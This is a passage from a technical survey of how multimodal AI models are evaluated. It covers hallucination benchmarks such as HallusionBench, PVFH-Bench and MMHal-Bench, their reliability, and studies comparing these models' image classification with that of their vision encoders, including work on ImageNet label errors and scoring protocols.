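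*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has 1,129 yes-or-no questions and 346 images, 181 of which are edited versions of others. GPT-4 compares each reply with the correct answer and marks it correct, incorrect or uncertain. The team reports both ordinary accuracy and the share of questions that a model answers correctly for every version of the image.

One item is about whether Delaware is the farthest north of several US states. GPT-4V answered correctly without a map. Guan and colleagues then showed it a map on which they had swapped Delaware and Arizona, and it gave the same answer, which was now wrong. They call this "language hallucination", meaning that the model's prior knowledge overrode the image. If a model answers wrongly about the original image, or switches to a wrong answer after the edit, they call the failure "visual illusion", which corresponds to misreading.

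By these rules, 22% of GPT-4V's failures were language hallucination, 46% were visual illusion and 32% were mixed or unclear. GPT-4V answered 65% of all questions correctly, but it answered only 29% correctly for every version of the image. On the edited images alone, its accuracy was 37.7%, slightly below the 39.1% that Guan and colleagues measured for random answers.

The rules probably attribute too many errors to language habits, because a model that fails to notice an edit will repeat its earlier answer, just like one that notices the edit and ignores it. The Delaware item gives somewhat better evidence of language habits, since GPT-4V gave the same answer with no map at all, but the model could still have misread the edited map. A separate question about where Delaware appears on that map would distinguish the two explanations. If the model located the state correctly and still gave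 the usual answer, it would have ignored what it saw.

Other benchmarks remove an object from a scene where it belongs. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) explains that the surroundings still make the missing object plausible. If a model reports a keyboard that has been erased from an image of a desk, but doesn't report one on a bare table, the error is more likely to come from a learned association between desks and keyboards than from poor visual recognition.

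### False premises and PVFH-Bench

Questions with false premises test a model differently, because it isn't asked whether the object exists. *MMOOC* (2026) distinguishes questions about an absent object, such as "What is the dog holding?" when there is no dog, from questions about an absent attribute, such as one about the colour of a hat that a man isn't wearing. The correct response is to point out the mistake or decline to answer.

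The best-documented hallucination benchmark of 2026 tests this directly. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, put four questions to each model about each of 258 COCO images. One image shows a person on a bench with a newspaper, and there is no magazine or television. The questions follow this pattern:

- Is the newspaper in the image?
- Is the magazine in the image?
- Is the television mainly in the upper half or the lower half?
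- Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?

The magazine is a lookalike, an absent object that resembles one in the image. Asking about it directly tests whether a model misreads the image, and asking where the television is tests whether it accepts a false premise. The last question combines both difficulties. The language model Qwen3.5-Flash grades the replies, and the score is the share that are correct.

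| Model | Present object | Lookalike, asked directly | Unrelated object, false premise | Lookalike, false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.8% | 79.8% | 93.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus with reasoning | 100.0% | 78.3% | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 97.3% | 82.6% | 83.0% | 68.6% |
| Seed-2.0-Lite with reasoning | 96.1% | 83.0% | 77.1% | 52.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 93.8% | 82.2% | 86.1% | 51.2% |
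| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8% | 67.1% | 60.1% | 28.3% |

If misreading were independent of accepting the premise, the last column would be close to the product of the two before it. For Qwen3.5-Plus without reasoning, that product is 0.798 × 0.938, or 74.9%, almost exactly the measured score. For Llama 4 Scout it is 70.7%, far above the measured 51.2%, so the false premise seems to make that model more likely to take the newspaper for a magazine.

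Explicit reasoning before answering made this worse. Across the five models that Wang and colleagues tested with and without it, reasoning lowered the average score on the last question from 60.9% to 40.2%. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on that question involved objects that the same model had correctly identified as absent when asked directly, so poor vision alone can't explain these errors.

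One of Qwen3.5-Plus's replies shows how this can happen. The question was whether a license plate was to the left or right of a street sign. In its written reasoning, the model concluded that the image contained no license plate. It then considered which nearby sign the user might have mistaken for a plate, and answered "right".

That interpretation can make sense in conversation. Someone who asks where the magazine is while looking at a newspaper probably means the newspaper, and a helpful reply would give its position and correct the word. Seed-2.0-Lite often gave such mixed replies. When the team had GPT-5.4-mini grade the same replies, Seed-2.0-Lite's score on the last question fell from 68.6% to 54.3%, while Qwen3.5-Plus's fell only from 74.8% to 72.1%. PVFH-Bench scores therefore depend partly on how strictly the grader treats attempts to be helpful.

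The labels appear sound. In a manual check, 41 of the 43 objects labeled present were in the image, and 113 of the 114 labeled absent were not. People also agreed with Qwen3.5-Flash's grading on 95.5% of 200 replies. But PVFH-Bench doesn't isolate habit, because its absent objects are either lookalikes or unrelated to the scene. To separate all three causes, a benchmark would have to combine PVFH-Bench's questions with edited images like HallusionBench's.

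### Free answers in MMHal-Bench and UniHall

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions about photographs. The questions fall into eight types, including attributes, counting, spatial relations and absent objects. GPT-4 rates each reply from 0 to 6 without seeing the image, using a list of what the image contains and a reference answer written by a person. A rating of 3 or more means that the reply contains no hallucination. More informative replies score higher, both among those with hallucinations and among those without.

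One item pairs a photograph of a slice of plain toast with the question "Is the jam on the bread made of strawberry?" LLaVA answered that it was. The reply contains a hallucination, so it can earn at most 2 points. As with the bird feeder, the rating doesn't show whether the error came from misreading the toasted surface as jam, from an association between jam and toast, or from the question's premise.

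The team chose questions that an early 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA got wrong, so its hallucination rate of 84% says little about ordinary use. Newer models do much better. Yang and colleagues report the following scores from November 2026, before any changes to the models:

| Model | POPE accuracy | MMHal-Bench rating (0 to 6) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.0% | 3.58 | 44.2% |
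| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.9% | 4.53 | 30.5% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 85.9% | 4.25 | 24.0% |

The smallest model does best on POPE and worst on MMHal-Bench. On MMHal-Bench's 96 questions, the 20-point gap between its hallucination rate and that of InternVL3.5-14B is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 6.5-point gap between the two larger models is only about one standard error, so it could be chance.

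PVFH-Bench includes no GPT, Gemini or Claude models. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) did test GPT and Gemini models on UniHall, a set of 2,170 questions about objects, misleading instructions and factual knowledge. Hallucination rates were 26.0% for GPT-5, 25.8% for GPT-5.1, 27.7% for GPT-5.2 and about 32% for two versions of Gemini 3. These models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. The rates also combine very different failures. Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinated on 14% of questions about whether objects exist but on 98% of those it should have refused to answer.

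### Do the tests give consistent results?

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, borrowed four measures of quality from psychometrics, the science of psychological testing. They applied them to hallucination benchmarks, using 20 versions of nine open models:

- **Test-retest reliability** is the correlation between models' scores when researchers run the same test twice with different random seeds.
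- **Parallel-forms reliability** is the correlation between scores on the original test and on a reworded version that should be equivalent.
- **Content validity** is the share of test items that have correct answers and test the intended kind of hallucination.
- **Criterion validity** is the correlation between the automatic scores and human judgements of the same replies.

A correlation of 1 means one set of scores predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Besides the benchmarks described above, Yan and colleagues tested OpenCHAIR, which extends CHAIR beyond a fixed list of objects, and GAVIE, which uses a language model to grade free-form answers.

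| Benchmark | Format | Test-retest | Parallel forms | Criterion validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes or no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER questions | Yes or no | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER descriptions | Description | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Description | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal-Bench | Free answer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Free answer | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

POPE gives nearly identical results when repeated, but very different ones when its yes-or-no questions are reworded. In one test, each question was negated, which reversed the correct answer. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79% to 50% because it answered "no" to almost every negated question.

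The figure of 0.36 may still make POPE look worse than it is. Negated questions also test whether a model understands negation, and people can be unsure what "no" means in reply to a question like "Is there no chair in the image?" The correlation is also based on only 20 model versions, so its true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.1 and 0.7.

The problem with scoring descriptions is that the score depends on their length, as it did for CHAIR. One version of InstructBLIP wrote an average of 105 words when told "Describe the image." and 10 words when told "Provide a description of the image." Its share of invented objects on AMBER was 15.1% with the first prompt and 3.7% with the second.

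POPE's high criterion validity means only that a script and a person usually agree on whether a reply is right, not that POPE predicts how often a model hallucinates in other tasks. Content validity was 0.84 for POPE and 0.90 for AMBER's questions. POPE's figure is close to the share of its labels that the RePOPE study found to be correct, roughly 85%.

MMHal-Bench's criterion validity of 0.75 is compatible with Sun and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with people on 94% of replies. Sun and colleagues checked only whether a reply contained a hallucination, while Yan and colleagues compared the graded scores, and it is easier to decide whether something is false than to rate how bad it is.

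Yan and colleagues therefore built their own benchmark, HQH, in which a language model checks the main answer and then counts any other false claims in the reply. HQH's correlations were 0.96 or higher on all three measures in the table. GLM-4V-9B hallucinated slightly less often than GPT-4o when only the main answers were checked (32.1% against 33.0%), but more often when the added explanations were included (42.2% against 37.0%).

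### What a low hallucination rate leaves open

Because CHAIR doesn't penalise omissions, Wang and colleagues, who built AMBER, also measured coverage, the share of the annotated objects that a description mentions:

$$\text{Cover} = \frac{\text{annotated objects mentioned}}{\text{all annotated objects}}$$

If annotators had listed a bird, a flowerpot, a plant, a wall and a table in the sparrow photograph, the description "A bird" would have a hallucination rate of zero and a coverage of 20%. Real models show the same trade-off. GPT-4V mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the image in 30.7% of its descriptions, compared with 23.6% for Qwen-VL, but it also covered more of the annotated objects (67% versus 49%). Cutting descriptions short reduced both hallucination and coverage.

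Hedging also lowers the measured hallucination rate. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, had people mark hallucinations in 20,000 replies and told them not to mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like". This rule is sensible because admitting doubt is better than inventing an answer, but a model that hedged about everything would have as few hallucinations marked as one that answered everything correctly. UniHall's basic hallucination rate is similarly lenient because it counts a reply as free of hallucination if it matches neither the correct answers nor the listed wrong ones.

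The scoring also favors broad answers. One MMHal-Bench question asks where someone took a photograph of an airport with a sign that reads "Welcome to Houston, Texas". The grading instructions for GPT-4 include an example reply that it was taken at an airport whose location "cannot be determined from the image", and they classify this reply as free of hallucination. Yet the model missed or failed to use a readable sign, which is a failure of perception.

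Under the same rule, a model asked what species the two birds on the flowerpot are would earn at least 3 points for "small brown birds" but at most 2 for "house sparrows", even though the second answer is much closer to the right name. Training a model only to lower its hallucination rate could therefore teach it to stop naming things.

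## Whether multimodal models classify images worse than their vision encoders

Image classification allows an unusually direct comparison between a multimodal model and its vision encoder. LLaVA-1.5 gets its image vectors from CLIP, which can classify images itself. If LLaVA names objects less accurately than CLIP, the loss must arise after the encoder.

### The gap in 2024

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested ten multimodal models on four sets of labelled photographs: ImageNet, Flowers102 (102 kinds of flower), Stanford Cars (196 car models) and Caltech101 (101 mostly everyday classes). They tested each model with a prompt that listed all the class names in random order and asked it to choose one, and again with a prompt that gave no list. They counted a reply as correct if it contained the photograph's class name. The contrastive models chose among the same class names. The table shows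 accuracy with the list.

| Model | ImageNet | Flowers102 | Stanford Cars | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | List too long | 10.2% | 0.0% | 62.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 51.1% | 58.3% | 45.1% | 90.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 56.0% | 62.0% | 66.6% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.6% | 79.9% | 58.2% | 94.2% |
| CLIP-L (LLaVA's encoder) | 74.8% | 76.0% | 77.5% | 95.8% |
| EVA-G (BLIP-2's encoder) | 79.2% | 81.0% | 90.2% | 97.9% |

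LLaVA-1.5-7B named 22.8% of the ImageNet photographs correctly when it was not given a list of class names. The contrastive models were more accurate in almost every comparison, although GPT-4 Turbo beat CLIP-L on flowers. Only the public models can be compared with their own encoders, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not said which encoders their models use.

Some of the gap comes from the scoring. Stanford Cars labels include the make, model and year, so a reply that leaves out the year is marked wrong. Kisel and colleagues later blamed this kind of text matching for the poor results when models weren't given a list of classes. But when Zhang and colleagues accepted synonyms on ImageNet, scores rose by only 2 to 3 points.

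### Changing how the model answers

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause, starting with the prompt. Rewording the question changed ImageNet accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason step by step raised its score from 60.6% to 62.2%.

Shorter lists helped much more but did not remove the gap, so long prompts can't be the whole problem. With 100 candidate classes from ImageNet, LLaVA scored 46.6% and CLIP-L 92.7%. With two, LLaVA scored 94.3% and CLIP-L 99.8%. When choosing between two flower names, LLaVA was right only 67% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while CLIP-L was right 97% of the time.

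The largest improvement came from not letting the model write its answer at all. Instead, the team calculated how probable the model found each class name $c$ and picked the highest. They also corrected for names that the model finds likely with any image:

$$\text{score}(c) = t \cdot p(c \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt}) + (1-t) \cdot p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

When $t$ is greater than 1, the second term is negative and penalises such names. Ranking by probability raised LLaVA's ImageNet accuracy from 22.8% to 35.3%, and the correction raised it to 47.6%. On Stanford Cars, the corrected ranking raised LLaVA's accuracy from 0% to 48.8%. Together, the ranking and correction closed almost half of LLaVA's 52-point gap to CLIP-L on ImageNet without changing the model. The method is slow because it needs a separate calculation for each of the 1,000 names.

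### What a probe finds inside the model

The remaining deficit could mean that the language model loses visual information as it processes the image. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on LLaVA's internal vectors. A linear probe takes such a vector $h$, calculates a score for each class,

$$s_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$$

and picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights $w_c$ and $b_c$, while the model itself stays fixed. Because the probe is so simple, it can succeed only if the vectors for different classes are already well separated.

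A probe on LLaVA's last layer classified 77.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 85.2% for a probe on CLIP-L, so the layer still contained most of the information needed to classify them. For flowers, another probe used only the last position in the sequence, from which the model generates the first word of its answer. That probe classified 94.5% of the flowers correctly, although LLaVA named only 5.9% when asked without a list.

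Part of the gap between LLaVA's answers and its probes arises because the probes were trained on labelled images. On ImageNet, such training raised even CLIP-L's accuracy by about 10 points, from 74.8% to 85.2%. LLaVA's best answers were about 30 points less accurate than its probe, so perhaps 20 of those points reflect information that the model contained but could not express in its answers.

A probe also doesn't show that the model can match images to names. LLaVA's vectors for tree sparrows could form a separate cluster from those for house sparrows without being linked to the words "tree sparrow". The probe learns this link from the labels, but LLaVA must already have learned it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it often hasn't, because its training included too few images paired with the right words.

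### Training on names

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the team trained only LLaVA's projector, teaching the model to answer "What type of object is in this photo?" with the class name. ImageNet accuracy rose to 85.7%, slightly above the probe on CLIP-L. Generating text therefore doesn't prevent accurate classification, and the unchanged language model could produce the right names once it received the image vectors in a suitable form.

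In the second, they counted how often each ImageNet class name appeared in LLaVA's original training data. LLaVA correctly classified 82.7% of photographs from classes with more than 10,000 mentions but only 3.0% from classes with fewer than 10. The rank correlation between mentions and accuracy was 0.76 for LLaVA and −0.13 for CLIP-L, so the classes that LLaVA's data rarely mentioned were not harder for CLIP-L to recognise.

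The count alone can't show which data matter, because names that are rare in LLaVA's image data are probably also rare in the text its language model learned from. Retraining gives firmer evidence. Retraining on captions that happened to contain the right name worked nearly as well as retraining on plain labels, with 92.0% accuracy on flowers compared with 97.6%.

### ImageWikiQA and the cost of not knowing the name

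Zhang and colleagues built ImageWikiQA to find out whether better classification helps with other questions. GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's 2,000 four-option multiple-choice questions from the Wikipedia pages of ImageNet classes. One question shows a guinea pig and asks for the native region of "this object". The team kept only questions that GPT-4 answered correctly when given the class name and could not answer without it.

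GPT-4 scored 100% with the name, by design, and 61.2% with the photograph. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 38.0% with the photograph and 55.9% with the name, so it often lacked the relevant fact as well.

The team then trained LLaVA on a mixture of ImageNet and its original instruction data. The model's ImageNet accuracy rose to 84.4%, and its ImageWikiQA score rose by 11.8 percentage points, to 49.8%. That closed about two thirds of the gap between its score when shown the photograph and its score when given the name. Training on ImageNet alone lowered the ImageWikiQA score to 30.6%, because the model lost other abilities.

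The remaining third may be due to failures of recall rather than misidentification. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues point out in *Too Late to Recall* that to answer such questions, a model must first form a representation of the object from the image and then recall facts about it. Many multimodal models recall facts less well than the language models inside them, so a model could identify the guinea pig and still fail to recall facts about guinea pigs.

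### Newer models on ten datasets

In December 2024, Liu and colleagues reported that several newer models classified images far better. They used the 26-option questions described earlier and gave contrastive models the same options. The last column is recalculated from their results without the logo collection.

| Model | Four general sets | Six fine-grained sets | Birds | Logos | Fine-grained without logos |
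|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 75.3% | 47.1% | 23.3% | 64.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.0% | 91.2% | 79.5% | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 93.0% | 85.6% | 88.5% | 63.6% | 90.0% |
| SigLIP | 95.1% | 93.0% | 93.7% | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| DFN-CLIP | 94.5% | 91.7% | 96.1% | 66.4% | 96.7% |

Qwen2-VL beat OpenAI's CLIP on eight of the ten datasets and SigLIP on three. On average, it did about as well as DFN-CLIP, the family of contrastive models its encoder comes from.

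The fine-grained average is misleading, however, because the 500 images in the logo collection count as much as the 25,000 food photographs. Contrastive models did badly on logos, perhaps because recognising a logo often means reading it. Without logos, DFN-CLIP leads Qwen2-VL by almost 6 points. On birds, Qwen2-VL made about five times as many errors as DFN-CLIP.

Scores on the general sets are too high to show much difference between models. OpenAI's CLIP scored 96.3% on ImageNet with 26 options, while Zhang and colleagues measured 74.8% for a similar version with all 1,000 classes. Models with nearly equal scores on the easier test may still differ on the harder one.

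### Why the newer models improved

Liu and colleagues exchanged the parts of LLaVA-1.5 one at a time and trained each combination in the same way.

| Language model | Encoder | General | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | CLIP | 75.3% | 47.1% |
| Vicuna | SigLIP | 78.8% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2 | CLIP | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2 | SigLIP | 91.3% | 70.2% |

With the CLIP encoder, replacing Vicuna with the newer Qwen2 added 14 points on the fine-grained sets. The better encoder helped on those sets only with the better language model.

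One possible reason is that Qwen2 knows more about what things look like. To test this, the team had a larger multimodal model describe each ImageNet photograph without naming its class. From these descriptions alone, Qwen2 picked the right class out of 26 in 90.7% of cases and Vicuna in 70.7%. For the borzoi, a breed of dog, the figures were 72% and 14%. Vicuna may also be worse at long multiple-choice questions, which would lower its score in both experiments.

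Training data also affected accuracy. When the team added about 49,000 examples that mentioned foods, accuracy on a food dataset rose from 71.0% to 77.2%. But adding ImageNet lowered average accuracy on the general sets from 75.3% to 68.6%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

That seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose model improved greatly with the same kind of data. When testing, Zhang and colleagues asked for a class name, as in the training examples, while Liu and colleagues asked for a letter from A to Z. A model that has practised writing names may get worse at choosing letters. But this can't fully explain the conflict, because scores also rose on ImageWikiQA, which is multiple choice.

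### Fine distinctions in FG-BMK

Telling apart similar species or aircraft remains much harder than recognising common objects. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents FG-BMK, a benchmark with 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images from 13 existing datasets. InternVL3's scores fell as the questions became more specific. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 99.8% at telling birds from insects, 90.8% when the options were different genera, such as albatross and gull, and 61.2% when they were species within one genus, such as two kinds of albatross. On yes-or-no questions about species, it scored 62.5%, or 25% after correction for guessing.

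Yu and colleagues also compared models' answers with linear probes on the vectors from their encoders. These are the results for Qwen3-VL:

| Images | Classes | Multiple choice | Yes or no | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 120 | 96.3% | 92.5% | 77.3% |
| Aircraft models | 100 | 92.3% | 81.4% | 55.7% |
| Skin conditions | 48 | 66.5% | 67.7% | 72.5% |
| Aircraft seen from above | 27 | 71.3% | 62.9% | 96.0% |

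They conclude that the encoder is an important limit for dogs and ordinary aircraft photographs, while the main problem for specialised images is connecting visual features with the right concept. The second conclusion is better supported. The probe separated 27 types of aircraft seen from above almost perfectly, so the encoder's features contained the visual differences, and training on specialised images greatly improved the answers.

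The first conclusion relies on an uneven comparison, because the probe had to choose among all 100 aircraft models, while each multiple-choice question offered only some of them. Qwen3-VL could not have chosen correctly 92% of the time if its encoder had failed to distinguish the aircraft. A low probe score may just mean that the information is in a form that a linear probe can't use.

Testing different encoders with the same probe gives better evidence that the encoder is a limit. On images of 200 bird species, a probe scored 79.8% with LLaVA's encoder and 91.6% with DINOv2, a model that learned from images without text. Training multimodal models doesn't remove their deficit for every kind of object. After training on aircraft photographs, they named 66.2% of aircraft correctly, compared with 95.4% for a specialised classifier. For cars, the figures were 90.6% and 97.1%.

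### Encoder or language model?

The projector seems to cause a small loss. Yu and colleagues found that probes on LLaVA's image vectors were on average 3.4 points less accurate after the projector than before it. They suggest the training captions are too coarse, for instance calling a particular species just a "bird". Retraining the projector with specific names recovered part of the loss.

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found far larger losses on six visual tasks, none of which involved naming. In one task, the model sees a marked point in a photograph and must pick the same point from four options in a second photograph. Directly comparing DINOv2's vectors for the points gave the right answer 81.9% of the time. A multimodal model built on the same encoder was right only 17.0% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

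The team then investigated which part of the models caused the errors. The visual information generally remained intact through the projector and most of the language model, and optimising the prompt helped little. When the team trained each part separately on 5,000 examples, with the same number of adjustable parameters, training the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. The models' answers also resembled those they gave to a blank image, which suggests that they often relied on learned expectations rather than the image.

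For classification, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues needed to train only the projector. The tasks may explain the difference. The language model can name an object if it receives a vector that leads to the right word, but to match two points it has to compare details of two images, which it rarely had to do in training.

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, offer an explanation that connects the two. They argue that multimodal models translate images into words and then reason about the words, which fails when there is no suitable word. They tested this by having models match parts of objects between photographs. Some parts had common names, such as a bicycle pedal, and others did not, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 65.3% on parts with names, close to the 68.6% achieved by comparing its internal vectors directly. On parts without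 names, it scored 47.9%, compared with 61.6% for its vectors.

Teaching models invented names for unfamiliar shapes substantially reduced the gap. Training them directly on the matching task worked even better, so current models rely on names as a shortcut, but the architecture doesn't require them. If the explanation is right, a species whose name a model has never connected with an image would be difficult for the same reason as an unnamed bicycle part.

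Other results suggest that models often fail to use what their encoders supply. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu (2026) improved the accuracy of several model families without training them, by masking images to highlight the regions that the deeper layers attended to. However, Takishita, Gala and colleagues report in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* that the language model can make up for some weaknesses in CLIP's vectors.

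Words in the prompt can also override the image. Heavy blurring lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on Yu and colleagues' yes-or-no questions about birds from 71.5% to 65.6%. A misleading sentence in the prompt, such as one saying that the bird seemed to be a black-footed albatross, lowered it to 28.7%. Misleading sentences lowered multiple-choice accuracy much less, from 74.0% to 63.0%, probably because the model could compare the suggestion with other names.

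### Common and fine-grained classes in 2026

The 2024 finding that multimodal models classify images worse than their vision encoders no longer holds in general for common classes. When the question lists a few dozen options, good multimodal models do about as well as good contrastive models. With ImageNet's full list of classes, the comparison depends more on how researchers pose the question and which labels they treat as correct.

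Comparisons with specialised systems are less favourable to multimodal models. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others on standard vision tasks, including ImageNet classification, and none came close to the best specialist system on any task. But those specialists are often supervised classifiers trained on the exact list of classes in the test, so they set a harder standard than the model's own encoder does.

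The original finding still largely holds for fine-grained classes. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a substantial gap between multimodal models and their own CLIP encoders. In FG-BMK, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also became less accurate as categories became narrower, and struggled with closely related species. Both models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the gap may have shrunk since.

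Multimodal models may misclassify birds partly because they misidentify the birds' features. When asked in FG-BMK to choose from all the listed options, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the labelled crown colour for 68% of birds and the labelled head pattern for 47%, compared with 56% and 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of these mistakes may be errors in the labels, and a model can recognise a species without describing each feature correctly. But a model that misses the spot on a tree sparrow's cheek has to rely mostly on the crown to tell it from a house sparrow.

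General benchmarks don't reliably reveal these weaknesses. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* also compares models' fine-grained classification with their scores on general questions about images. Models with similar general scores differed widely in fine-grained accuracy.

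## How the classification protocol and wrong labels change the result

The same model can score very differently on the same ImageNet photographs because researchers pose the question in different ways and many of the labels are wrong. Kisel and colleagues measured both effects by testing five multimodal models alongside contrastive models and supervised classifiers. They concluded that much of the multimodal models' deficit in earlier studies was "an artifact of noisy ground truth and flawed evaluation protocol".

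### One photograph under three protocols

One ImageNet photograph of a spaniel on a beach was originally labeled "Sussex spaniel", but annotators working with Kisel and colleagues identified the dog as a cocker spaniel.

In the closed-world protocol, the prompt lists all 1,000 class names and tells the model to choose the one that best describes the main object. A script then checks whether the reply matches the label exactly, ignoring capitalization. Qwen3-VL replied "American Cocker Spaniel", which isn't on the list, so the reply counts as wrong with either label.

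In the open-world protocol, the prompt is a request for the most specific name for the main object, with a few examples such as "blue morpho butterfly" but no list of classes. A text encoder turns the reply into a vector, and the class whose name has the most similar vector becomes the prediction. The reply "American Cocker Spaniel" is matched to "cocker spaniel", which is correct under the new label but wrong under the original one.

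In the multiple-choice protocol, the model picks a letter from four options. Suppose a photograph of a cocker spaniel is wrongly labelled "Sussex spaniel", and the other three options are random classes, such as a teapot, a pier and a violin. A model that recognises the cocker spaniel will probably still choose "Sussex spaniel", because it is the only dog listed, and get credit for a wrong label. "Cocker spaniel" can't be one of the other options, because Kisel and colleagues excluded every class that their annotators had found in the photograph.

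### Three scores for LLaVA-OneVision

Strict closed-world scoring gives no credit for a reply that isn't on the list of class names, even a close one like "American Cocker Spaniel". Kisel and colleagues correct for this by replacing each such reply with the class that has the most similar name, as in the open-world protocol. The table shows accuracy on 31,250 photographs with their original labels.

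| Model | Replies outside the list | Closed-world | Closed-world, corrected | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 26.8% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.9% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.5% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

LLaVA-OneVision gave a reply outside the list for 8,364 photographs. About 36% of these replies were incomplete versions of a listed name, such as "street sign" for "traffic or street sign". The correction raised the model's score by 9.3 points without changing any of its replies. According to Kisel and colleagues, the correction led to the right class for 44% of these out-of-list replies, by their new labels. The figure falls to 40% without the 572 photographs for which they accept any answer.

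Removing the list from the prompt added another 9.3 points. The correction can't explain this gain, because both protocols match replies to class names in the same way. LLaVA-OneVision seems to handle long or complicated prompts badly. On a sample of 625 photographs, it scored 42.6% when it had to reply with a class name, but 7.7% when it had to reply with the class's number on the list. Its score also fell from 42.6% to 27.2% when each request contained ten photographs instead of one. GPT-4o lost only 4 points when replying with numbers and nothing when given ten photographs per request.

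The protocol also changes the ranking. InternVL3.5 comes second of the four models in the strict closed-world test and last in the open-world test. Earlier studies found that models usually do better when given a list of classes, but here that holds only for InternVL3.5 and GPT-4o. Kisel and colleagues attribute the difference to the text matching in the earlier studies.

Matching by similarity has its own weakness, because the score depends on the text encoder. The same open answers from Qwen3-VL scored from 57.7% to 68.7%, depending on the encoder and on whether the class names stood alone or in short phrases. For their main comparison, Kisel and colleagues used the encoder and protocol that gave each multimodal model its best score. This slightly favored these models over the contrastive models and supervised classifiers, which had only one protocol.

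The order of the photographs also affects accuracy. When each request contained ten photographs of the same class, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% and Qwen3-VL's from 63.5% to 77.0%, because the models tended to give all ten the same label. ImageNet's files are often stored in one folder per class, so a script that sends them in order could accidentally inflate the scores.

### Easily confused options

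The table shows how the choice of distractors affected GPT-4o's accuracy on 625 photographs, one from each class, with the original labels.

| Wrong options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three random classes | 99.6% |
| Three classes with similar names | 95.9% |
| Three classes that look easily confused to a supervised classifier | 90.7% |
| All 999 other classes | 74.7% |

Similar names don't always make good distractors. For "computer keyboard", the method finds "typewriter keyboard" and "laptop computer", but for "lens cap" it finds "swimming cap" and "shower cap", which are easy to rule out. Kisel and colleagues therefore also chose distractors from the mistakes of EVA-02, the best supervised classifier in their study. They report that accuracy dropped by 10 to 15% as a result. GPT-4o lost 9 points, and Qwen3-VL lost 13.5, from 99.3% to 85.8%.

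These results help explain why studies disagreed about multimodal models. When Liu and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision on ImageNet with 25 random distractors, it scored 94.0%. The 72-billion-parameter version scored less than half that in the strict closed-world test. The larger model scored lower because its task was harder and the scoring was stricter, not because it recognised less.

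Random distractors also hide wrong labels. The annotators had rejected the original label for 88 of the 625 photographs. GPT-4o made only two or three mistakes when scored against the original labels, so it must have chosen the rejected label for at least 85 of the 88, probably because the other options were even worse. In some photographs, the annotators had found only one object and the new label conflicted with the original. When the options for these photographs included both labels, GPT-4o chose the new one about half the time.

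### New labels for 31,250 photographs

ImageNet's problems were well known before 2026. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) examined the best classifiers' remaining apparent errors by hand and found that nearly half weren't errors. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2025) documented wrong labels, overlapping classes, duplicate images and differences between the training and test photographs.

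For the comparison with multimodal models, the team relabelled all 50 test photographs in each of 625 classes. Trained annotators recorded every object that belonged to one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Because 1,000 classes are too many to remember, the software showed them a model's 20 most likely classes for each photograph.

| New labels | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One, same as the original | 16,177 | 51.8% |
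| One, different from the original | 1,894 | 6.1% |
| Several, including the original | 10,756 | 34.4% |
| Several, without the original | 1,078 | 3.4% |
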